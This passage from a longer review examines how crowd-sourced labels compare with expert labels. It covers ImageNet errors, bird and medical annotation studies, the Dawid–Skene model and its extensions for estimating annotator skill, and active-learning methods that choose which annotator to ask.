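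This procedure spends more money where workers disagree, which is sensible if disagreement is the main sign of error. It doesn't help with categories where workers agree on the wrong answer. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found several such categories in ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-category version that researchers use as a benchmark. They had an expert relabel the validation pictures for four members of the weasel family. The original labels were correct for 68% of the pictures labeled as minks, 44% of those labeled as weasels, 32% of those labeled as polecats and 2% (one of 50) of those labeled as black-footed ferrets. Most of the other pictures labeled as black-footed ferrets showed domestic ferrets.

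The workers' ignorance of ferrets is only part of the explanation. The category's full name was "black-footed ferret, ferret, Mustela nigripes", so someone looking at a pet ferret could reasonably have said yes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that workers saw only one proposed label and had to say whether it was valid, so they couldn't choose a better one. A biologist would have noticed the problem with the name, but an ordinary worker might have noticed it too if "domestic ferret" had been shown as an alternative.

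Estimates of the overall error rate have risen as researchers have checked the labels more thoroughly. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an earlier figure of 5.83%, from crowd workers who reviewed pictures that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures should have had more than one label.

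Volkov and colleagues attribute the flaws largely to minimally trained crowd workers, but their own annotators weren't specialists either. They trained seven people in-house, including dog enthusiasts and car buffs, who also used suggestions from image-recognition models. The team had time to look things up, and corrected one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also had to keep revising the category definitions as they worked, which is hard to do with crowd workers who have already finished and left. So training, time and better questions can replace some expertise, though Volkov and colleagues accept that their annotators may still have missed distinctions between similar species.

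Relabelling doesn't guarantee correct labels. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier corrections of the validation set and found that about 57% of the pictures had been reviewed by more than one study. The reviewing studies all agreed on only 33% of the set.

The errors also affect how models compare. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models against the new labels, accepting any valid label for a picture, general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6 percentage points. Models trained in the conventional way on labelled pictures gained at most 1.2 points, and the strongest of them gained 0.05. A likely reason is that these models had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes, which the old labels counted as correct.

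### Birdwatchers and paid workers

In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) compared paid workers with citizen scientists, unpaid enthusiasts who contribute to research. The citizen scientists in this case were birdwatchers, whose expertise comes from experience and who often have no formal qualification. Van Horn and colleagues reached skilled birdwatchers through the Facebook page of eBird, a service for recording sightings. Professional ornithologists at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology served as the experts. They defined the categories and checked the images, but were not part of the comparison.

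Both groups took the same quizzes, naming the species in ten photographs of sparrows or shorebirds. To give the paid workers a fair chance, the quiz offered fewer than 40 possible answers and a gallery of pictures for each. The birdwatchers still made only a quarter to half as many errors. One birdwatcher's label was more accurate than the combined vote of ten paid workers, who got more than 30% of the sparrows wrong. A birdwatcher took about 8 seconds per picture and a paid worker about 19, so the ten votes took about 24 times as long in total. Van Horn and colleagues used plain majority voting. They accepted that giving more weight to better workers would have helped, but doubted that it could close such a large gap.

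The gap disappeared when the task was to mark the positions of 11 body parts, such as the beak and tail. Paid workers were as accurate as citizen scientists and tended to be faster. The citizen scientists came from a broader group of followers this time, so they may have been less skilled than the quiz takers. But years of birdwatching probably add little to this task, because almost anyone can find a beak.

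The ornithologists then checked the labels in existing datasets. They found 494 errors, or 4.4%, in CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird pictures in 200 categories that Mechanical Turk workers had filtered. The workers had also thrown away an average of 11.6% of the correct pictures of each species, often the difficult ones. In ImageNet's training set, 260 of the 1,294 pictures labeled "kite" were wrongly labeled, compared with only 11 of the 1,300 labeled "magpie", a bird that is much harder to confuse with anything else.

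### What label errors do to a trained model

These errors did surprisingly little harm in training. Van Horn and colleagues swapped the labels of 5%, 15% or 50% of the pictures in their dataset and trained classifiers on the result. With 5% or 15% of the training labels wrong, the classifiers' error rate on a clean test set rose by much less than 5 or 15 percentage points. Random errors are spread across many wrong labels, so the correct examples usually outweigh them.

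Random swaps are kinder than real mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern. But a second experiment used real search results for 40 species, with the same expert-checked test set each time:

| Training pictures kept | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All search results, unchecked | 6,475 | 0.78 |
| At least three worker votes in favour | 5,002 | 0.77 |
| Five worker votes in favour | 1,277 | 0.68 |
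| Approved by experts | 5,257 | 0.78 |

About a fifth of the unchecked pictures were mislabeled, but removing them did not measurably improve the classifiers. Requiring five votes made the classifiers worse because it left so few pictures. A developer with a limited budget would have done better to collect more pictures than to clean the ones available. However, the classifiers were typical of 2015 and the search results were already fairly accurate, so these results don't justify skipping checks in general.

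Errors in the test set distort accuracy scores. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that identifies every bird correctly scores only 95%, and one that has learned the same mistakes can score higher. Van Horn and colleagues concluded that experts are most needed to label the test set.

### Hate speech

Hate speech is harder to label than a bird photograph, which has a right answer even if few people know it, because people also disagree about what hate speech is. The disagreement between activists and crowd workers mentioned in the previous section comes from Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), which treated the activists as experts because of their knowledge of the subject. The crowd workers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better than those trained on the crowd's labels.

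Expertise evidently doesn't shift labels in a fixed direction, since the community members in the Chicago study saw more aggression than the outsiders did. The better classifier is also weaker evidence of better labels than it seems, because labels that follow a consistent rule are easier for a program to learn, whether or not the rule is correct.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a smaller gap between crowd and expert labels. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification stage answered two questions about TikTok content: whom it referred to and what its attitude was. A domain expert then relabelled 120 items without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items (a kappa of 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another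 (an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47), as one would expect if most of the workers' disagreement was random.

Screening and narrower questions may explain why this crowd did better than Waseem's, but the platform, the period and the definition of hate speech also differed. With only one expert and 120 items, the result also has a margin of error of about six points either way.

### Reviews, charts and everyday objects

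Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence that the form of the task matters, in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They collected labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, using two versions of the task. In the simple version, annotators chose which aspects a sentence mentioned (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect. The researchers trained several models on each group's labels and scored the models from 0 to 100 against a separate test set.

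For the simple version, expert and crowd training labels gave almost the same results. The best model trained on expert labels scored 86.4, and the same model trained on crowd labels scored 85.6. For the harder version, the corresponding scores were 71.5 and 65.5, and another model fell from 64.0 to 51.3. Poor training labels did considerable harm here, which qualifies the reassuring result from the bird photographs.

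Finding the word "pizza" in a review takes no special knowledge, but a majority vote works only if people can give identical answers. If three workers mark "pizza", "the pizza" and "the pizza with mushrooms", there is no majority, even though all three understood the sentence. Crowd workers often marked overly long phrases or split one phrase into several, and the final crowd-labeled dataset contained noticeably fewer labels than the expert's.

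The expert was a PhD student who had experience with this kind of annotation and had helped curate the original dataset. The student accepted 1,333 of its labels, revised 92 and removed 10. Part of the expert's advantage therefore probably came from knowing the research group's rules about where a phrase begins and ends. Workers could learn such rules with more practice, but that practice couldn't replace ten years' experience with sparrows.

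Other recent studies found little difference between crowds and experts. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) turned crowd votes into probabilities instead of keeping only the label with the most votes. Three expert annotators also independently estimated how likely each object was to belong to its class. The experts estimated about 0.75 to 0.85 for clear cases and 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones, similar to the crowd's figures. A split vote can therefore be useful evidence that a picture is unclear.

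In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), people rated the quality of charts and dashboards from 1 to 5. Oddly, individual crowd ratings were closer to the expert ratings (0.55 to 0.59 points away on average) than to the crowd's own average (0.64 to 0.70 points away). This can happen if the experts usually gave the crowd's most common rating, in which case they added little, but it would also happen if they had seen the crowd's ratings first.

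The term "expert" is still used as loosely as it was in 2008. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) compared five crowd workers with three experts, who were the paper's own authors. People who wrote the guidelines will follow them more closely than people who have just read them, so a gap between the two groups in such a study may have little to do with knowledge of the subject.

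### When to expect a gap

The best predictor of how closely crowd labels match expert labels is whether the answer depends on something that most people don't know and can't see in the example. Crowds did well at finding beaks, ordering events and recognising complaints about food, but badly at telling sparrows apart. The ratings of historical concepts in the previous section followed the same pattern. The gap is likely to be especially large when an item has a tempting wrong answer, such as a common animal that resembles a rare one, because workers will converge on it.

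Developers can close some gaps between crowd and expert labels more cheaply than by hiring experts. If workers understand the material but answer in different forms, developers can give them fixed options or more practice. If two categories overlap, as ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook" do, someone has to redefine them, because even an expert can't label them consistently. If the labels depend partly on values, as with hate speech, developers have to decide whose judgement the system should follow before they can say which group is more accurate.

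A small pilot is a better test for such a gap than the workers' agreement with one another. An expert labels perhaps 100 randomly chosen examples, and the developers use those labels to measure how the accuracy of the crowd's vote changes as they add workers. If accuracy is still rising at five votes per example, more votes may be the cheapest improvement. If it has levelled off well below the expert's, as it did for the sparrows, the money is better spent on having people who know the subject label the data, starting with the test set.

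## Estimating each annotator's skill from the labels

A majority vote counts a careful expert's label the same as a careless beginner's. Developers could get more accurate results if they knew how accurate each annotator was, but on a crowdsourcing platform they often have neither the annotators' credentials nor an answer key. They can still see which annotators agreed with each other, which is enough to estimate each one's accuracy if the annotators mostly make their mistakes independently.

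Suppose that each annotator's accuracy is known. An annotator who is right 95% of the time labels a photograph as species B, and two annotators who are each right 65% of the time label it as species A. Suppose also that these are the only possible answers and that they were equally likely beforehand. If the truth is A, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021. If the truth is B, it is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116. The probability of A is therefore 0.021 / (0.021 + 0.116), or about 0.15, even though two of the three annotators chose A.

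The same calculation gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. The stronger annotator's vote weighs 2.94 and each weaker one's 0.62, so it takes five weaker annotators to outweigh the stronger one, and even then the probability of A is only 0.54. A random guesser's vote weighs zero. The vote of someone who is right only 5% of the time weighs −2.94, because reliably wrong answers are as useful as reliably right ones once the developer reverses them.

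### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard way to estimate the accuracies comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure the errors in patient records when nobody knew a patient's true response. Their model has three parts:

- Each item i has a true label, which nobody observes.
- A share p(c) of all items has the true label c.
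- Each annotator j has a confusion matrix. Its entry π_j(c, k) is the probability that annotator j answers k when the truth is c.

If we knew the true labels, we could work out the confusion matrices by counting. The example above showed how to work out the probable true labels from the confusion matrices. When both are unknown, expectation-maximisation (EM) guesses one and then improves each in turn. Here q_i(c) is the current probability that item i has the true label c.

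1. Start with the votes: set q_i(c) to the share of annotators who gave item i the label c.
2. Re-estimate the annotators (the maximisation step). The new p(c) is the average of q_i(c) over all items, and

   π_j(c, k) = [sum of q_i(c) over the items that j labelled k] / [sum of q_i(c) over all the items that j labelled].

3. Re-estimate the true labels (the expectation step). If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, then

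   q_i(c) = p(c) × Π_j π_j(c, y_ij) / Σ_d [p(d) × Π_j π_j(d, y_ij)],

   where the products run over the annotators who labelled the item and the sum runs over all possible labels d.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the first round, annotators who often agree with the majority get confusion matrices that show fewer errors. Their votes then count for more, which changes some of the probable labels and, in turn, the matrices. Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure" in their abstract. Each round fits the annotators' labels at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so it is worth running it from several starting points.

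A full confusion matrix can show biases that a single accuracy figure can miss. If 90% of the growths in a collection are malignant, a reader who calls 80% of malignant growths malignant, but also calls 80% of benign ones malignant, is right 74% of the time. This reader's answers carry no information, because each answer is as likely for a benign growth as for a malignant one, so they cancel out in step 3.

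### Why agreement is enough

With three annotators and yes-or-no questions, a short calculation can estimate each annotator's accuracy without an answer key. Let s be twice an annotator's accuracy minus one, so that a guesser has s = 0 and a perfect annotator has s = 1. If two annotators make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, they agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂) / 2.

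For the three annotators above, s is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The strong annotator agrees with each weak one on 63.5% of items, and the weak ones agree with each other on 54.5%. A developer who sees only these agreement rates can double each and subtract one, which gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09. The strong annotator's s must then be √(0.27 × 0.27 / 0.09) = 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%.

A square root can also be negative, so accuracies of 5%, 35% and 35% produce exactly the same agreement rates. No number of extra labels from these three people would rule out this mirror-image solution. EM normally avoids it by starting from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that the crowd is right more often than not.

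### Harder items, classifiers and uneven skill

In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator has the same chance of being right on every item with the same true label, whether the picture is sharp or blurred. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), added the difficulty of the item:

P(annotator j is right about item i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j × b_i)),

where a_j is the annotator's skill and b_i, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when b is 1 but only 55% of the time when b is 0.1. A mistake on a hard picture therefore counts less against someone than a mistake on an easy one.

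In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard, this method got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, which is presumably a mistake for 1 to 25. The good annotators labeled 95% of the hard images correctly, so if most annotators had been good, majority voting would almost never have been wrong. With two good annotators and 48 bad ones, who labeled only 54% of the hard images correctly, majority voting would be wrong about as often as reported. The simulation therefore tests how well a method finds a few experts in a poor crowd.

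The method also helped with real workers, though by less. Whitehill and colleagues had 20 people on Mechanical Turk say whether the smiles in 160 photographs were "enjoyment" smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, or social ones. Two certified coders of facial expressions provided the reference standard. The method matched the coders on 125 photographs, and majority voting matched them on 115. Both methods still fell well short of the coders, since answering "social" every time would have matched them on 102.

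*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) also uses the content of each item, by training a classifier while estimating the annotators' skill. In step 3, the classifier's prediction for each image replaces the overall share p(c), so the prediction in effect counts as an extra vote. The training step then fits the classifier to the updated probabilities.

They tested it on breast scans, using biopsy results as a reference standard that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

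| Radiologists | Combined labels: majority | Combined labels: joint method | Classifier: majority | Classifier: joint method | Classifier trained on biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 experts and 3 novices | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Simulated, 1 expert and 7 novices | 0.872 | 0.967 | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| Four real radiologists | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.909 |

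The method improved the labels most when the annotators were one expert and seven novices. With the real radiologists, it barely improved the labels, but it did improve the classifier. The simulated radiologists were designed to make independent mistakes and differed greatly in skill. Real radiologists' mistakes are probably less independent, and their skills probably vary less. The real data also included only 75 lesions, so small differences between the methods mean little.

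As Raykar and colleagues acknowledged, some radiologists are better at spotting certain kinds of lesion. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, allowed for this by making each annotator's accuracy depend on the item's features. A fuller account, *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (2013), gives the yes-or-no version as

P(annotator j is right about item x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_j · x + g_j))),

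where x is a list of measurements of the item, w_j holds one weight for each measurement, and g_j sets the annotator's general level. If one of the measurements is blurriness, a large negative weight means that blurred pictures badly affect this annotator.

Letting an annotator's estimated skill vary with the item comes closest to what people mean by expertise, since a historian is an expert on history and not on biology. In simulations where each of five annotators was always right about one cluster of items and wrong 35% of the time elsewhere, this method did much better than training on majority votes.

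The evidence from real specialists is weaker. In one test, five cardiologists judged whether parts of the heart wall moved abnormally in 220 ultrasound cases. Training on the label from the cardiologist the model selected for each item worked better than training on a randomly chosen cardiologist's label. But there was no independent diagnosis, so Yan and colleagues treated the majority vote of the same five cardiologists as the truth. The test therefore shows that the model could predict which cardiologist would agree with the majority, but the majority may have been wrong.

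The extra detail also requires more data. In a test on 75 breast lesions, each with eight measurements, the model had to estimate nine numbers for each of three radiologists and nine more for the classifier, a total of 36, from about 30 training lesions. It still beat each radiologist and the majority-vote baseline, but the weights for an individual radiologist are too uncertain to support much interpretation.

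### Known answers and a few expert labels

Questions with known answers screen out careless workers and can also improve the estimates for the workers who stay. In EM, the developer fixes q_i at 1 for the right answer on those questions and estimates everything else. The known answers anchor the confusion matrices and rule out the mirror-image solution, while the workers' other labels still contribute to the estimates.

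Questions with known answers give only a rough estimate of a worker's accuracy when used alone. If a worker's true accuracy is 80%, the share they get right on 20 such questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. Twenty questions are enough to tell an excellent worker from a guesser, but not to tell a worker who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 85%.

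The timing of those questions also matters, because workers' accuracy can change as they get tired or learn the task. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) tried to predict whether each of 49 workers would get the next item right. Each worker had made an average of 134 judgments about whether web pages were relevant to a search. With fewer than 25 known answers per worker, spreading some of them through the job tended to give better predictions than using them all at the start. Dawid and Skene's model cannot represent these changes in accuracy, because it assumes that a worker's confusion matrix stays the same throughout the job.

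If no known answers exist, an expert can create some by labelling a small random sample. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, developed methods that score workers on such a sample and use the scores to weight their votes on everything else. They did so because the accuracy of existing methods can collapse suddenly. In simulations on a dataset of 3,196 chess positions, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, and Whitehill and colleagues' method all stayed accurate at first as the share of poor workers grew, then dropped steeply. With expert labels, the drop came at a higher share of poor workers.

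Even with the expert's sample, less skilled workers can still outvote a more skilled one, depending on the weights. The second version of the method reverses the answers of workers who tend to be wrong, then gives every vote a weight between 0.5 and 1. Any two workers who agree can therefore outvote a third, however skilled, as the two weaker annotators would in the example at the start of this section.

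Neural networks can also use a small trusted set. In *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Younesian, Hong and colleagues (2020) describe training a separate network on each annotator's labels and then running it on the trusted items. If the network trained on one person's labels gives the trusted pictures of cats an average probability of 0.2 for "dog", the estimate is that this person labels 20% of cats as dogs. For data that arrives in batches, they developed another method that keeps updating the confusion matrices. It reduced the labels' error rate by over 30%. When an expert also relabelled 10% of the data, chosen for being informative, the resulting classifier was more than 90% accurate.

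Some deep-learning methods can estimate annotators' confusion matrices even when each item has only one label. However much computing power they use, these methods work only if the annotators, on average, give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

### How often majority voting is good enough

Most developers who crowdsource labels never use any of this. Sheshadri and Lease, in *SQUARE* (2013), asked whether they are missing much. They compared majority voting with five more elaborate methods on real crowd labels, without giving any method known answers. These are the average accuracies over seven datasets of yes-or-no questions:

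| Method | What it estimates about each worker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Nothing | 79.2% |
| ZenCrowd | One accuracy figure | 77.2% |
| Whitehill and colleagues | Skill, alongside each item's difficulty | 78.7% |
| Raykar and colleagues, without the classifier | Confusion matrix, with a prior expectation | 80.9% |
| CUBAM | Skill, bias and areas of strength | 81.5% |
| Dawid and Skene | Confusion matrix | 82.2% |

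The 1979 method did best, but it beat majority voting by only three percentage points, and two newer methods did worse than the vote. No method improved on majority voting for deciding which of two events came first, where the vote was already very accurate. Majority voting was only 66% accurate at recognising spam, but no method improved on it there either, perhaps because 100 examples were too few to learn from. Still, in significance tests that also let the other methods use known answers, majority voting tied for the best result on only one of the seven datasets, the one about the order of events.

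Sheshadri and Lease then kept the record of who had labelled what but replaced the labels with artificial ones, so they could control the workers' accuracy.

| Workers' average accuracy | Majority voting | Dawid and Skene | Dawid and Skene, with answers known for 20% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| 65% | 67.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| 75% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| 85% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
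| 95% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Skill estimates helped most with mediocre crowds, since good crowds made few errors to correct. When workers' accuracy averaged 55%, many were wrong more often than right, and Dawid and Skene's method did no better than majority vote until it had some known answers. One would expect this if the method sometimes settled on the mirror-image solution, in which the labels are reversed.

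Sheshadri and Lease noted with some suspicion that the gains in this table are much larger than those on the real labels. The artificial workers made random, independent mistakes, just as these methods assume, while the real workers' mistakes probably overlapped more. All the data predate chatbots.

On the real labels, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method stayed at about 82% no matter how many known answers it was given. A developer with a reasonably good crowd can probably start with plain Dawid–Skene and a small checked sample, and add known answers only if the sample shows a problem.

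### Too few labels per person

Crowd workers often label only a handful of items. In one of the benchmark's datasets, 269 workers sorted websites into four ratings by how adult their content was. They gave 3,317 labels in all, or about 12 each. A confusion matrix for four categories has 12 numbers to estimate, so there was only about one label per number. The matrix would have 1,332 numbers to estimate for the 37 kinds of sparrow that a birdwatcher might have to choose from.

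Having few labels can also make the estimates far too certain. A worker who gets three out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. The usual remedy, which Raykar and colleagues included, is to start with an expectation about workers in general. A developer who expects about 70% accuracy might treat every newcomer as if they had already answered ten questions and got seven right. Three correct answers then raise the estimate to 10/13, or 77%. This is sensible, but an expert who labels only a few items will look much like everyone else. Estimating a single accuracy figure instead of a full matrix also helps, but it misses biases.

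### When the majority is wrong together

Copied or shared mistakes do more damage than random ones because they can be mistaken for skill. In the earlier example, the three annotators had accuracies of 95%, 65% and 65%. If the two weaker ones paste every question into the same chatbot, they agree with each other 100% of the time, and each still agrees with the strong annotator on 63.5% of items. With these figures, the formula gives the two weaker annotators an accuracy of 100% and the strong one an accuracy of 63.5%. These estimates fit the labels perfectly but rank the weaker annotators above the strong one.

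Shared mistakes also push the final probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. If ten workers with an accuracy of 65% answer independently and all say A, the probability of A is 0.998. If they all copied one source, the probability is still 0.65, but the method will give 0.998. As Jung and Lease point out, checking workers against each other can't protect against collusion or a bias that the whole crowd shares.

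Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Take the 50 rechecked ImageNet "black-footed ferrets", only one of which was real, and suppose that nine ordinary workers accept all 50 and a biologist accepts just the one. Dawid and Skene's method would conclude that the biologist recognises black-footed ferrets 2% of the time, and would all but ignore the biologist's objections. More workers of the same kind would make the conclusion firmer. The community members in the Chicago study could suffer the same fate if a developer pooled their labels with those of a dozen graduate students, since the method would put down the extra aggression they saw to false alarms. (Where a disagreement has no single right answer, a model with one hidden true label doesn't fit in the first place.)

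An inferred skill score measures how well a person's answers fit the pattern in everyone else's. It is a good guide to accuracy when the crowd's mistakes are scattered, but a poor one when an expert knows something the others don't. Test items with known answers can correct the score only if they include items the crowd gets wrong, so someone who knows the subject well enough has to choose them.

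## Active learning that chooses whom to ask

The methods in the previous section estimate annotators' skill from labels that a developer has already paid for. A developer can also use such estimates while still collecting labels, to decide who should label the next example. Ordinary active learning instead sends every question to the same source.

### Uncertainty sampling and the perfect oracle

The usual rule is uncertainty sampling, which means asking about the example the current model is least sure of. If the model separates two classes with a straight line, this is the example nearest the line.

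Suppose 1,000 tumours differ only in size, and every tumour above some unknown size is malignant. The model puts its boundary midway between the largest tumour known to be benign and the smallest known to be malignant, so its prediction is least certain for the tumour in the middle. Labelling that tumour roughly halves the number still in doubt, so about ten labels chosen this way are enough to classify all 1,000. Labelling ten tumours at random would leave about 180 in doubt on average, if the cut-off is near the middle of the range.

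This search for a cut-off only works if the answers are right. After one wrong answer, all the later questions fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, and an annotator who is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten answers right in a row.

In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) rejected four assumptions that active learning usually makes about the oracle: that it is never wrong, that it always answers, that there is only one, and that its answers are free or all cost the same. None of these assumptions holds for people. For example, a dermatologist may decline to diagnose a blurred photograph, and a specialist charges more than a student.

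### Choosing the example and the annotator together

Donmez and Carbonell's method gives a score to every possible pair of an example and an annotator, and picks the best pair that the budget allows. The value of labelling an example, V, is high if the model is unsure about it and about many similar examples, since one label then helps with all of them. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, set out the three scores, each designed for a different problem with annotators:

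| Problem | Score for a pair |
|---|---|
| The annotator may not answer | Chance of an answer × V / money spent so far on this example |
| The annotator may be wrong | Chance of a right answer × V / price |
| Prices vary | V − price |

The developer usually has to estimate these chances. The method does this by grouping similar examples and spending part of the budget on questions about the most typical example in each group. It assumes that an annotator who doesn't answer one of these questions probably won't answer similar ones either, which Wray and Zilberstein call a strong assumption.

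In an example with V = 1, a reliable annotator charges 0.5, and a cheaper one, who is right 60% of the time, charges 0.125. The second formula in the table gives the reliable annotator 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the cheaper one 0.6 / 0.125 = 4.8, so the method selects the cheaper one. But an annotator who charged 0.125 and tossed a coin would also beat the reliable one, with a score of 4, even though a coin toss contains no information. This happens because the formula gives credit for right answers and deducts nothing for wrong ones.

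The formulas can also fail when some annotators are often wrong and others often don't answer. In an extreme scenario simulated by Wray and Zilberstein, one annotator always answered correctly and charged 1. The other two charged 0.01, but one was right only 1% of the time and the other answered only 1% of the time. The formula for annotators who may not answer leaves out accuracy, so it ranked the one who was nearly always wrong first. The formula for annotators who may be wrong leaves out the chance of getting no answer, so it ranked the one who rarely answered first. Multiplying V by both chances and dividing by the price would have given all three the same score. Wray and Zilberstein's method planned several questions ahead and kept track of how many of the labels collected so far were probably right. It matched or beat the original formulas in all five of their simulated scenarios.

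In *Active Learning from Crowds* (2011), Yan, Rosales and colleagues built on their earlier model, in which an annotator's skill varies with the item. Their algorithm looks for a point that is close to the classifier's boundary and that at least one annotator can label reliably. It finds the real example nearest to that point, asks the annotator with the best estimated reliability there to label it, and retrains the classifier. In a demonstration with three simulated annotators, each skilled on one cluster of galaxies, the algorithm never asked one of them for a label, because that annotator's cluster was far from the boundary and the classifier already handled it.

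They also tested the algorithm on 1,000 sentences from scientific texts, each labelled by five people. The full method did best. Modelling annotators' skill but choosing sentences at random came second, ahead of choosing sentences by uncertainty and taking a majority vote. On this data, modelling skill therefore helped more than selecting sentences by uncertainty. However, the method ignores prices, so it can't be used to decide when a better annotator is worth ten times the money.

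An algorithm can also control how long an annotator works. Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic set a time limit for each annotation, accepting more mistakes in exchange for cheaper labels. In simulations on three document-sorting tasks, they found that this could make learning more efficient.

### Crowds and experts screening medical abstracts

Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015), in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*, factored prices into the choice of whom to ask and used labels from real crowd workers and experts. Their task came from systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on a medical question. Experts, usually doctors trained in evidence-based medicine, may read thousands of abstracts to find the 5% or so that are relevant.

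| Review | Abstracts | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Proton beam | 4,749 | 5.1% |
| Appendicitis | 1,664 | 14.5% |
| DST | 8,071 | 2.3% |
| Omega 3 | 5,774 | 5.3% |

Professional reviewers had already screened every abstract, and five Mechanical Turk workers had judged each one. The algorithm could buy these labels one query at a time. A crowd label cost 1 unit and always came in sets of five, while an expert label cost 100. The ratio reflected pay of about $1.50 an hour for crowd workers and $150 for a trained physician. Missing a relevant abstract counted as a loss of 10 and including an irrelevant one as a loss of 1, because the main purpose of a review is to find the relevant studies.

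The aim was to label these particular abstracts, so a wrong crowd label did harm twice: it misled the classifier and was itself a wrong final answer. The algorithm starts with crowd labels for 100 random abstracts and then works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier on all the labels bought so far.
2. It estimates the current loss. Abstracts with an expert label add nothing. For abstracts with only crowd labels, it takes the majority vote and adds the chance that the vote is wrong times the cost of that mistake. If the crowd voted "irrelevant" but there is a 15% chance that the abstract is relevant, this adds 0.15 × 10 = 1.5.
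3. It does the same for abstracts with no labels, using the classifier's prediction in place of the vote.
4. For each unlabelled abstract, it works out what the total loss would be if the crowd said "relevant" and if the crowd said "irrelevant", and averages the two according to how likely each answer is.
5. For each abstract with crowd labels, it makes the same calculation for an expert's answer.
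6. It scores each possible query as (current loss − expected loss afterwards) / price.
7. It picks a query at random, with higher scores more likely, adds the answer, and returns to step 1 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a crowd query would remove 0.3 of loss, partly by improving the classifier's predictions for other abstracts. At a price of 5, it scores 0.06. An expert query that would remove 1.5 at a price of 100 scores 0.015, so it ranks lower even though it would remove five times as much loss. If the expert charged 20, the expert query would score 0.075 and rank first. Because step 7 is random, an algorithm with only these two options would choose the expert 20% of the time at the higher price and 56% at the lower one.

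The random choice lets the algorithm correct for its own selectivity. If 50 of 1,000 abstracts are relevant, and an algorithm picks each relevant one with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.1, it will pick on average 25 relevant and 95 irrelevant abstracts. About 21% of that sample is relevant. Dividing each count by its selection probability gives 50 and 950, which recovers the true share of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the training examples this way.

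Running every calculation in full would take too long, so the algorithm looks only one query ahead and considers only the 100 least certain abstracts for each kind of query. It also treats the benefit of asking an expert as the expected loss on that one abstract, ignoring any improvement to the classifier.

### What the mixed strategy achieved

Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ones that chose abstracts by uncertainty sampling. Using only the crowd reduced the loss quickly at first, but progress stalled as the workers' mistakes built up. Using only experts eventually worked well but was inefficient on a small budget. The third method sent each abstract to the crowd first, then to an expert if the vote wasn't unanimous. This wasted money early on and never caught the abstracts that all five workers got wrong.

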